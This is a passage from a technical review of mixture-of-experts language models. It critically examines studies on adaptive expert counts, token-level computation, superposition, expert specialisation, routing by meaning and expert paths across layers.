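Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMoE*, varied the number of experts without adding free ones. They fine-tuned two existing models, OLMoE with 7 billion parameters and Qwen1.5-MoE with 14.3 billion. Their router gives each expert its own selection probability $p_i$, and the probability of choosing a particular set $S$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - p_i)$$

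as long as the size of the set lies within fixed limits. Take three experts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a limit of one or two experts per token. The first expert alone scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288, and the first two together score 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, so the pair is more likely. If the second expert's probability were 0.3, the scores would be 0.504 and 0.216, and the first expert alone would be the better choice.

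The router samples a set of experts at random during training and is meant to take the most probable set afterwards. Using more experts carries no penalty, and only the upper limit constrains it. Zhao and colleagues also describe no new balancing loss, though random sampling spread tokens more evenly in a version with a fixed number of experts.

OLMoE normally uses eight experts per token. When the number could vary, it used an average of about 6.8 on legal text, 6.6 on translation and 6.4 on grade-school mathematics. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting to the difficulty of each task. However, Qwen1.5-MoE, which normally uses four experts, averaged exactly three on each of these tasks.

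The changes in accuracy also count against their interpretation:

| Task | OLMoE: experts used | Change in score | Qwen1.5-MoE: experts used | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 84.5% | −0.04 | 75% | +2.70 |
| Translation | 82% | +0.36 | 75% | +3.22 |
| Mathematics | 80% | −1.82 | 75% | −4.29 |

Mathematics got the fewest experts in OLMoE, yet it was the only task on which using fewer experts clearly hurt either model. If the router gave computation to the tasks that needed it most, mathematics would probably have gotten more experts than the other tasks. The law and translation results are rough, since each test had only 100 examples and another language model graded the answers. The mathematics test had 1,319 problems with definite answers.

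### Which tokens got more

The studies partly disagree about which tokens receive more computation:

| Model | More computation | Less computation |
|---|---|---|
| HMoE | Tokens the researchers consider complex | Simpler tokens |
| MoE++ | Verbs, then nouns | Word fragments |
| LongCat-Flash, first layer | Most other words | Function words, numbers, punctuation |
| OLMoE with ProbMoE | Rare tokens, punctuation, word fragments | Common tokens, numbers, some concrete words |

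In MoE++, the verb "touch" used an average of 1.77 ordinary experts out of a possible two, while word fragments such as "pper" usually used fewer than 1.5. In ProbMoE, however, fragments were among the tokens that used the most experts. Punctuation got little computation in LongCat-Flash's first layer but a lot in ProbMoE. The models differ in their data, training and routing, so perfect agreement is unlikely, but their results should agree more than this if a single quantity called "difficulty" determined how much computation each token got.

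Even within ProbMoE, the pattern is not simple. Across 656,000 tokens, rarer ones used more experts on average, but Zhao and colleagues' examples of tokens that used many experts include the line break, the colon and the question mark, which are presumably very common. Their examples of tokens that used few include "meat" and "downward".

The results for LongCat-Flash and ProbMoE clearly agree only on numbers, which get less computation in both models. This may explain why mathematics also got relatively little in both. A page of arithmetic contains many digits, so its average can be low even if the model uses a lot of computation at a few crucial steps. LongCat-Flash used more ordinary experts on English benchmarks than on Chinese or mathematical ones.

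### Is this difficulty?

Cook and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how many training steps a separate small network needed to learn it. Each of these networks was trained on only one task, so no task counted as hard merely because it was rare.

None of the language-model studies measured anything comparable. Wang and colleagues chose examples that seemed complex to them. Jin and colleagues looked at types of words and at whole benchmarks. They write that simpler tasks do not necessarily use fewer ordinary experts, but their example suggests that they do, since ARC Challenge, a set of hard science questions, used more than ARC Easy. The LongCat team starts from the reasonable idea that some tokens are harder to predict than others, but its analysis doesn't compare prediction error with the number of experts used.

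Zhao and colleagues don't measure the difficulty of their tasks either. The order matches the scores of their fine-tuned OLMoE with eight experts, which were 29.0 on law, 31.6 on translation and 50.2 on mathematics. But these scores can't be used to rank the tasks, because the first two are grades from a language model and the third is the percentage of exactly correct answers.

Rarity is probably the closest of these measures to learning time, since a model gets less practice on rare tokens and should learn them later. The two still differ, because a rare chemical name may need little processing once the model has seen it a few times, while some very common words take a lot of context to interpret.

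Sorting tokens by what they are is also a problem because the router assigns computation to the token the model is reading, while the loss depends on the next token. In "12 × 17 = 204", the hard part is predicting "204", which the model does while processing the equals sign. The number of experts used on "204" therefore doesn't show how much computation went into predicting it. The best hint of a link between computation and prediction difficulty comes from LongCat-Flash's last layer, where tokens just before a punctuation mark in a Chinese passage tended to get less computation, perhaps because the punctuation was easy to predict. The team suggests that early layers respond to the token itself and later layers to how hard the next one is to predict. This is plausible but rests on a handful of passages.

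A better test would be to train several small language models, record how many training steps they need to predict each token of some new text well, and then compare this with the number of experts a larger model uses at the position just before that token. Comparing only tokens that are about equally common would separate difficulty from rarity. Meituan has released LongCat-Flash's weights, so other researchers could run this test on it. The test would show how much computation the model uses when the next token is hard to predict, but not whether the router picks the right experts for it, which is the subject of Case 9.

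### The original ingredients, together and apart

No language model here combines all the ingredients of Cook and colleagues' network:

| Ingredient | HMoE, up to 3 billion | MoE++, up to 7 billion | LongCat-Flash, 560 billion | ProbMoE, up to 14.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working experts of different sizes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Free skip option | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure against costly experts | Penalty by size | Weighted balancing loss | Fixed average number | Upper limit only |
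| Price that rises as the model masters a task | No | No | No | No |
| Random dropout of low-weight experts | No | No | No | Partly, through sampling |

A skip option and some pressure to use it have worked together at full scale, but experts of different sizes have only been used in models with up to 3 billion parameters. None of the four has the performance-dependent penalty, which did the most to make Cook and colleagues' networks agree with one another. Dropout may matter less here, because top-k routing already cuts off every unselected expert, so the model cannot come to rely on experts with tiny weights.

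The studies mainly measured quality, speed and the use of experts within single layers. Wang and colleagues found that experts of similar size received similar tokens and that larger experts were more specialised. Jin and colleagues found that the mix of experts used varied between benchmarks, especially in the early and final layers. Neither result shows that a model regularly uses a particular group of experts across layers for a given task.

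MoE++ comes closest to having pathways in its design. Its router adds a learned transformation of the previous layer's routing scores to its own, so a token's route so far influences where it goes next. Jin and colleagues call this a "pathway-aware router". With it, the scores varied less and average accuracy rose from 47.5 to 47.7, a negligible gain. They did not check whether expert paths became more regular, or whether the model could still perform a task with all experts outside that task's usual path disabled.

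None of the studies checked whether a second training run produces the same allocation of computation, though Cook and colleagues did this check with 20 networks. Researchers could do it without matching up experts between runs, just by counting how many ordinary experts each kind of text uses in each layer and comparing the counts from two runs.

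## Case 5: what individual experts respond to, from toy models to the largest

Published studies disagree about what individual experts do. Some describe experts with recognisable functions, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas, and others describe experts that process a mix of unrelated text. Both descriptions are probably right, because the tokens an expert responds to most strongly often have something in common, while most of the tokens it receives do not. Researchers have also suggested that experts respond to more consistent kinds of input in sparser models and are more sensitive to meaning in larger ones, but the comparisons behind both ideas have serious confounders.

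### Superposition in a toy model

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually think of each feature as a direction in the network's vectors. A vector of ten numbers has room for only ten directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than ten features in it, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

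Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another. To read a feature, it projects the stored vector onto that feature's arrow and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present, each with a value of 1, each reads 0.5 instead. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together.

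Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition in toy MoEs. The input is a list of feature values, some of them zero. The router picks an expert, the expert compresses the list into a few dimensions, and the network has to reconstruct the list from them. They measured how much of a dimension each feature $i$ has to itself in a given expert:

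$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|^4}{\sum_j (\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}_j)^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the expert's arrow for feature $i$, and the sum covers all features, including $i$. In the example with three arrows, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. A value of 1 means the expert represents the feature without interference from the others.

They then counted clean features in networks with 100 features, ten experts, ten dimensions per expert and top-1 routing. They trained 100 networks from ordinary random weights and another 100 in which the router began by assigning particular features to each expert. That gives 1,000 experts for each kind of start:

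| Clean features in the expert | Random start | Start with assigned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 9 |

With a random start, an expert had 0.7 clean features on average, and nearly half the experts had none. With assigned features, the average was still only about 1.0, and each expert had ten dimensions. One reason may be that the selected expert has to reconstruct everything in the input, including features that other experts represent better. The task is easier for an expert in a language model because several experts usually run at once, and the layer adds their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it.

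The clean features did affect routing. After a random start, experts with one clean feature received an average of 9.6% of all inputs, but 67% of the inputs in which that feature appeared alone. The experts cleanly represented only the features with the most weight in the loss. When all features had equal weight, every expert represented all of them in superposition.

The paper also claims more generally that MoEs have less superposition than dense networks, and that superposition falls further as the share of active experts falls. In the main comparison, the researchers divided 20 dimensions among 1, 4, 10 or 20 experts, and superposition decreased with each step. But the share of active experts hardly changed between the three MoEs, at 25%, 20% and 25%, so the decrease must have come from something else, such as having more and smaller experts. The superposition formula may also exaggerate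 the effect. It weights each expert by its average gate weight and then divides by $k$. If the gate weights already sum to one, as the description implies, the extra division makes superposition look lower than it is in models with several active experts. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs best at every level of sparsity.

Chaudhari and colleagues are unsure whether their findings transfer to real MoEs, because their data are synthetic and their networks have no attention. One prediction to test in larger models is that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models.

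### Are neurons cleaner in sparser language models?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, ran this test on 12 language models. The 58 concepts they chose included parts of speech, elements of computer code and commands in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers to detect it using between one and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron closely tracks the concept, but if the classifier needs many, the network has spread the concept across them.

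In MoEs, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while in dense models a single neuron did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, also did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven billion. Among the MoEs, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral 8×7B, which activates 25%. This is the pattern one would expect from the toy model.

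However, the method favours MoEs because, for each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and, in MoEs, from any expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, which makes 1,024 candidates, while a dense model has only one per layer. With more candidates, it is more likely that one contains a suitable neuron by chance. The same problem affects the comparison between MoEs, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and Mixtral has eight.

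They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. This is reasonable for studying what the expert represents, but the router may already have done most of the sorting. Suppose 95% of the test tokens an expert receives are verbs. A classifier that always answers "verb" then gets an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1.) Unless the researchers rebalanced the sample after filtering it, some of the high scores could reflect routing rather than clean neurons.

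Researchers could remove both advantages fairly easily by splitting the dense models' blocks into as many random groups of neurons as the MoE has experts and testing the dense models and the MoE on identically balanced samples. Until someone does that, the finding supports the toy model only weakly.

### What one expert receives

Even if every neuron responded to only one thing, an expert could still respond to many, since it can contain one neuron for herbs and another for computer code. Model developers have reported conflicting impressions of what whole experts do. Mixtral's developers wrote, in a passage that *RouterInterp* quotes, that "we do not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic. OLMoE's developers, by contrast, found that their model used clearly different experts for different domains.

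Herbst and colleagues propose a middle position, that experts are fine-grained task specialists. For each expert, they found the passages where it changed the token's vector most, measured by the size of its output times its gate weight. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label based on the top 20 passages. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another continues patent and legal text, and a third completes rules from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

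To test each label, they showed another language model ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts were, and asked which passages fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

*RouterInterp* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that an expert serves many unrelated kinds of input. Its argument starts from the fact that text contains far more topics, grammatical constructions and styles than a layer has experts. If there were 1,000 kinds of input and 64 experts, each expert would have to handle about 16 kinds on average. These could be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated.

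The paper gives two reasons to expect a single expert to respond to unrelated kinds of input. Kinds of input that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, for the same reason that superposition works. And when load balancing covers only a narrow set of tokens, it pushes related tokens into different experts, as Case 3 described. Such an expert can still have clean neurons, because the router can send it two unrelated topics and it can use different neurons for each.

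### Breaking routing down with sparse autoencoders

To identify the kinds of input, *RouterInterp* uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train on another model's internal vectors. The encoder turns a vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$ that is almost entirely zeros, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

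TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder for OLMoE has 32,768 entries, but only 32 can be active for any one token. With so few active at once, each entry tends to represent one recognisable feature, which undoes some of the superposition in the original vector.

For each expert, the researchers estimated how much removing each feature would change whether the router selects that expert, and took the 20 features with the largest effect. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 groups on average in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. If an expert served one coherent domain, the paper argues, there should be a single group. Random features would fall into about

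$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

groups. The observed values are between the two but closer to chance.

Both reference points are questionable. The prediction of exactly one group is too strict, because an expert in medicine could easily have features in several, such as drugs, anatomy and hospital administration. The figure for chance is correct only if all 50 groups are the same size. If some are much larger than others, random features land in the large groups more often and occupy fewer groups, so the experts may be less coherent than the gap between 11 and 16.6 suggests. Counting groups also treats all features as equally important, so an expert with 10 features from one topic and 10 stray ones can score 11, the same as a much more scattered expert.

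Still, a single domain seems unlikely to cover 11 of 50 groups. The written explanations also suggest that an expert can respond to more than one domain, since one expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

### Why the labels score well on one test and badly on another

*RouterInterp* also tested labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method. A language model had to predict whether an expert was active in a passage, given only the expert's description. The test used ordinary tokens that the router sent to the expert, and the expert was active in 15% of the passages:

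| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b: F1 | OLMoE: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the expert's strongest responses | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* description from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labels had scored above 0.8 in the original study partly because half of those passages were positive, so always answering "active" would have scored 0.67. The choice of positive passages probably matters more. Herbst and colleagues used the passages that the expert responded to most strongly, while *RouterInterp* drew from everything the expert received. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero on the wider test.

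This resolves much of the disagreement. The expert that closes LaTeX brackets may well respond most strongly to LaTeX while also processing many unrelated tokens. Its label would then describe its peak activity well but poorly predict which tokens the router sends it. *RouterInterp*'s descriptions predict routing better, but a score of 0.49 or 0.60 still leaves a lot unexplained, and a description with dozens of parts doesn't give an expert a simple role.

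Neither test shows which of the model's predictions depend on the expert. Herbst and colleagues came closer with another experiment on OLMoE. For each of 30 experts, they used the expert's label to write new sentences in which it should help predict a particular word. For an expert that completes idioms, the word might be "room" at the end of "the elephant in the room". They then estimated how much the expert's output raised the score of that word.

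In most cases, the chosen expert was among the top eight in its layer. But OLMoE activates only eight experts per layer and the rest contribute nothing, so almost any active expert will be in the top eight unless it lowers the word's score. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the chosen expert 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it had picked eight of the 64 at random. The result shows that the labels can predict routing in new sentences. The researchers did not disable the expert, so we don't know whether the model would fail to complete those sentences without it.

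Their evidence that experts have fine-grained rather than broad specialities has a similar weakness. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. However, merging groups can never increase this measure (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and usually decreases it. An expert that promotes "zebra" more than average and "horse" less than average looks specialised until the two words are in the same group. The larger groups are not exact mergers of the smaller ones, but one should still mostly expect any expert to score higher with finer groups.

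### Routing as a matter of geometry

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* asks why similar tokens go to the same experts at all, and answers that a linear router can hardly do anything else. Write $\mathbf{h}_i$ for token $i$'s vector when it reaches the router, its hidden state, and $P$ for the matrix of all the router's weight vectors, so that $P\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of expert scores. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the few directions in which hidden states vary most. The paper's first proposition is

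$$\|P\mathbf{h}_i - P\mathbf{h}_j\| \le \|P\Pi\| \, \|\Pi(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\| + \|P(I - \Pi)(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\|$$

The left side is how much two tokens' expert scores differ. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch that distance. The second term covers all remaining directions and is usually small. If the router stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, the scores of two tokens 0.1 apart along the main directions can differ by at most 0.3 plus the second term.

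Similar hidden states therefore get similar router scores and usually go to the same experts, although a small difference can change the choice when scores are nearly tied. Very different hidden states can also get the same scores. The paper's measurements on five models show both patterns. Its abstract overstates this by calling hidden-state similarity "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, since the proposition and the measurements support only "sufficient".

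The second proposition concerns load balancing. It treats each hidden state as a part $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ that all tokens share plus a part $\boldsymbol{\xi}_i$ that differs between tokens and averages out to zero:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_i$$

Imagine two experts for which the shared part adds 3 to the first one's score and 1 to the second one's. Every token then leans towards the first expert, whatever its content. A simplified balancing loss penalises the distance between the average routing probabilities and an even split. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the differing parts cancel in the average and only the effect of the shared part remains. To minimise the loss, the router has to make that effect the same for every expert:

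$$P\boldsymbol{\mu} \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

In the example, the shared part might now add 2 to both scores. Only differences between scores affect routing, so $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ in effect has no influence, and the router assigns tokens by what distinguishes them.

Measurements in gpt-oss-20b fit this account. Its hidden states became more alike in deeper layers, but its expert scores did not, because the router had largely suppressed the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without a balancing loss, showed no such suppression. But it was also trained with a different optimiser, and its hidden states did not become more alike in deeper layers, so its router had less to suppress.

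This account is compatible with the other two, because routing will follow whatever the hidden states encode, whether that is topics or grammar. The propositions explain how the router uses hidden states to choose experts, but they don't answer the harder question of what those states encode.

### Sixty models, the same mathematics problems

The paper also tests whether the resulting patterns make sense to people. Sixty models had solved 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and the researchers compared how three MoEs routed the written solutions. The abstract reports that expert overlap between different models answering the same question is only about 60%, no higher than between different questions. The different models in this figure are the ones that wrote the solutions, not models whose experts are compared with each other, which would mean little without a way to match the experts.

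For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use. They then compared sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of 20 experts that share 15, or three quarters, have a similarity of 15/25, or 60%. The similarity was about 60% between two models' solutions to the same problem, and also between one model's solutions to two different problems. One model's repeated solutions to the same problem overlapped much more.

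Routing thus depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. This is a reason for caution about inferring what an expert does from the subject of a text. It is weaker evidence that routing ignores meaning, because two models may solve a problem by different methods or explain it in different words, and the problems all came from one subject, competition mathematics.

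Studies that record routing only while a model reads can miss differences that appear when it writes. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon were routed to nearly the same experts. The patterns diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question. The paper suggests that the late layers were preparing the start of the reply, which is much the same for every prompt. An instruction-tuned model without reasoning training did not show a comparable overlap, so the effect may occur only in some models.

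### Does routing by meaning appear with scale?

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested the effect of meaning on routing more directly. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. For instance, "carry" has different senses in "people carry camping gear" and "sound carries over water". If routing depends on meaning, the shared word should activate more of the same experts when its sense is the same in both sentences. In a second test, they kept the rest of the sentence fixed and replaced a word such as "glorious" with a close synonym ("splendid") or a less similar word ("notable").

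Models with few experts share some by chance more often, so the researchers corrected for this. With $N$ experts, $k$ of them active and $o$ shared, the score is

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Mixtral has $N = 8$ and $k = 2$, so two random selections share 0.5 experts on average. If the observed average were 1.4, the score would be (1.4 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 0 means overlap at chance level, and 1 means identical selections.

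All six models had significantly higher scores when the meaning was the same, by a few hundredths on this scale. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, and Olson and colleagues report that it was generally larger in bigger models. They suggest that routing by meaning may emerge with scale, and that earlier studies missed it because their models had too few experts.

The word "emerge" is too strong. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the smallest of the six, already shows a significant effect. What remains is the claim that the effect grows with size, which rests on these models:

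| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Active experts (routed + shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 64 | 6 + 2 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 46.7 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 billion | 16 | 1 + 1 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 141 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 128 | 1 + 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 + 1 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the clearest pattern, but it differs from Mixtral in much more than size:

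- It has 32 times as many experts per layer. Mixtral's router can choose among 28 pairs, and DeepSeek-R1's among about 400 trillion sets of eight, which allows much finer distinctions.
- It has a shared expert that processes every token, which may leave the routed experts freer to specialise.
- Its developers used different training data and a different balancing method, and trained it further to reason at length.
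- Olson and colleagues gave it a different prompt, which began its reasoning with a remark about working out the word's meaning.
- *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* suggests that Mixtral's experts specialise little because they probably started as copies of a dense model's blocks.

Neither explanation fits Llama-4-Scout, which showed a pronounced effect despite being smaller than three of the other models and having only 16 experts. The trend is suggestive at best, since it rests on six models from three families and has one clear exception. OLMoE was not among the six, and the studies that examined it used other measures, so it cannot extend the comparison to smaller models.

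The measure can show that routing responds to a change of sense, but not how much of routing depends on sense. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be about similar topics, and the router could be responding to the topic. The test with a fixed sentence avoids this problem, though words with similar meanings may also be used in similar grammatical ways. A family of models that differed in size but had the same number of experts, training data and balancing method would be a much better test of scale.

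### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that mathematics and law mostly use the same experts, although one might expect them to use different ones if routing responds to meaning. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and calculated each expert's average router probability in each domain.

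They then compared the top experts of each pair of domains, taking as many experts as the model activates per token. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE activates eight experts, and two lists of eight that share seven have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so two domains typically had seven or all eight of their top experts in common. The lowest value was 0.53, in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

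Wang and colleagues use the term "standing committee" for the experts that rank consistently high in over 80% of domains. They report that these experts receive most of the routing weight and handle reasoning structure and syntax, while the other experts handle specialist knowledge. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has such a committee even though its two shared experts are meant to take over this kind of general work.

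Their procedure probably makes the overlap look larger than it is. Unless they specified otherwise, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. If every question ended with the same cue, such as "Answer:", the last token would be identical in every domain. Its hidden state would be fairly similar across domains, so by the first proposition above, it would be routed to fairly similar experts. The Wimbledon result for gpt-oss-20b shows how misleading the end of a prompt can be.

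Averaging adds to the problem because ranking experts by their average weight favours generalists. An expert that gets 5% of the weight on every question ranks above one that gets 40% on a tenth of the questions in each domain and nothing on the rest, since the second averages only 4%. The second expert may still be essential for some questions.

A committee of generalists is still plausible, since all English text shares grammar and common words. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* attributes it to information that all the hidden states share. It also fits *RouterInterp*'s finding that experts handle many kinds of input. But frequent use does not show that an expert matters more than others. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that load balancing works against the model's natural structure would need a training experiment to support it.

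Individual experts may be the wrong thing to interpret. Ye and colleagues argue that the path a token takes across layers has a clearer meaning than any single expert along that path (see Case 7).

### Would another training run produce the same experts?

Each model examined in these studies came from a single training run. Nobody knows whether OLMoE, retrained from different random weights, would again have an expert for closing LaTeX brackets or one that handles both C++ and spices. An unrelated pairing like the second could be due to chance, and another run could produce a different one. There appears to be no published study that compares which tokens go to which experts when the same language MoE is trained from several random seeds.

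Several studies have trained language MoEs from multiple seeds for other reasons. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) used five seeds for a model with 50 million active parameters and found that the loss on most kinds of text varied by only 0.01 or 0.02. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) trained four routing configurations from three seeds each. Perplexity varied by about 0.03, and the share of unused experts stayed between 0% and 6%. Neither comparison covers what the experts in use were doing. Similar loss doesn't show that they were doing similar things. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) argues that models can route quite differently and predict text equally well.

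The closest evidence comes from vision. *PRISM* (2026) describes an MoE that learns from several existing vision models, its teachers, and sends material from different teachers to different groups of experts. When the researchers used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between the experts of different runs, the same division of experts among teachers appeared with every seed. The division was sharp in the early and middle layers and more mixed in the deepest one.

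This shows that a division of labour can recur when the training data contain a few clearly separate sources. Ordinary text doesn't divide as clearly, and with 64 experts, the best matching would show some resemblance even between unrelated runs. Researchers could correct for that by matching the experts on one set of texts and measuring their agreement on another. Small language MoEs would be enough for a first attempt, and *Slicing and Dicing* has already shown that training five of them is feasible.

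## Case 6: paths across layers in models of 0.9 and 16 billion parameters

The studies in Case 5 mostly looked at experts one at a time. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) followed tokens through all 24 layers of a language model with 0.9 billion parameters. Tokens with similar linguistic functions tended to take the same expert paths. Sharing a router between neighbouring layers made the paths more concentrated and improved accuracy. It also improved accuracy in a model with 16 billion parameters, but the researchers did not report that model's paths.

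### More paths than training tokens

The smaller model has 16 experts per layer and top-4 routing. Gu and colleagues define a path by the highest-scoring expert in each layer, so it is a list of 24 experts. The number of possible paths is

$$16^{24} = 2^{96} \approx 8 \times 10^{28},$$

which they round to $10^{29}$. If a path included all four selected experts, there would be 1,820 possible sets per layer and about $10^{78}$ paths. Training took 400,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which makes about 1.7 trillion tokens. Even if every token had taken a different path, training would have covered only about one path in 50 quadrillion.

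Gu and colleagues argue that ordinary routing is therefore statistically inefficient, because almost all paths get no training signal. But the model doesn't have to learn each path separately. It has 384 experts, and each one learns from every token it receives, whatever path the token took. If the load were even, each expert would process a quarter of all tokens, or more than 400 billion. The number of paths is a serious problem only if the right way to process a token depends heavily on which experts processed it before.

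### How concentrated the paths are

In the abstract on Apple's website, Gu and colleagues write that tokens cluster into "a small fraction of paths". This is bound to be true of any sample, since a few million tokens can't occupy more than a few million of $10^{29}$ paths. A more informative measure is path entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{\mathbf{e}} P(\mathbf{e}) \log_2 P(\mathbf{e})$$

Here $P(\mathbf{e})$ is the share of tokens that take path $\mathbf{e}$. Four equally common paths have an entropy of 2 bits. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. The effective number of paths is $2^H$, which is 4 in the even case and about 3.4 in the uneven one.

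Gu and colleagues measured path entropy on 7.18 million tokens, in the ordinary model and in one where every four consecutive layers share a router:

| | Separate routers | Router shared by four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Path entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Effective number of paths | 4.82 million | 2.31 million |
| Different paths observed | 6.26 million | 5.11 million |
| Tokens with a path to themselves | at least 74% | at least 42% |

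The last row follows from the number of different paths. Every path that occurs more than once accounts for at least two tokens, so with $U$ different paths and $N$ tokens, at least $2U - N$ paths must occur exactly once. In the ordinary model, at least about three quarters of the tokens took a path that no other token in the sample took. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tokens follow a few well-used pathways.

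Paths still repeat far more often than chance would predict. If each layer chose its top expert independently and evenly, one would expect no repeated paths among 7.18 million tokens. In the ordinary model, about 900,000 tokens took a path that another token had already taken. So some tokens share well-used paths, while most take a path of their own, at least when a path has to match in all 24 layers.

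The sample is also too small to measure the entropy well. With 7.18 million tokens, the entropy can be at most 22.78 bits, which it reaches if every token has its own path, and the ordinary model is already close to that. A larger sample would probably raise both models' values. The one-bit gap may also be an underestimate, because the limit lowers the ordinary model's value more.

### Words that travel together

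Gu and colleagues then looked at which words took the same path. Some paths processed mainly punctuation, and others processed people's names, verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. The models were not trained to group words this way, and the grouping also appeared in the ordinary model. The groups were more concentrated when layers shared routers.

The evidence for this is word clouds for a selection of paths, so it is unclear how many of the millions of paths show such a clear pattern. Similar words may also share a path simply because the router responds to the word itself. A path for punctuation is not surprising if the router sends every comma the same way regardless of context.

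Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, measured a similar pattern in six released models with 7 to 132 billion parameters. They trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its path alone. It was right for 72% to 89% of tokens, depending on the model and on whether the path included all the selected experts or only the top one. However, always guessing a word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time. The classifier may also have seen the same words in training, so it may have learned the routes of particular words rather than of nouns or verbs in general. Testing it only on words it had never seen would help to separate the two. Paths therefore group tokens linguistically in much larger models too, with no clear trend by size. Case 7 considers whether paths carry more meaning than the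 word itself.

### One router for several layers

Gu and colleagues propose PathMoE, which divides the layers into blocks and gives each block a single router. Each layer keeps its own experts. Within a block, expert 5 in one layer and expert 5 in the next have different weights, but the same router vector decides which tokens each receives.

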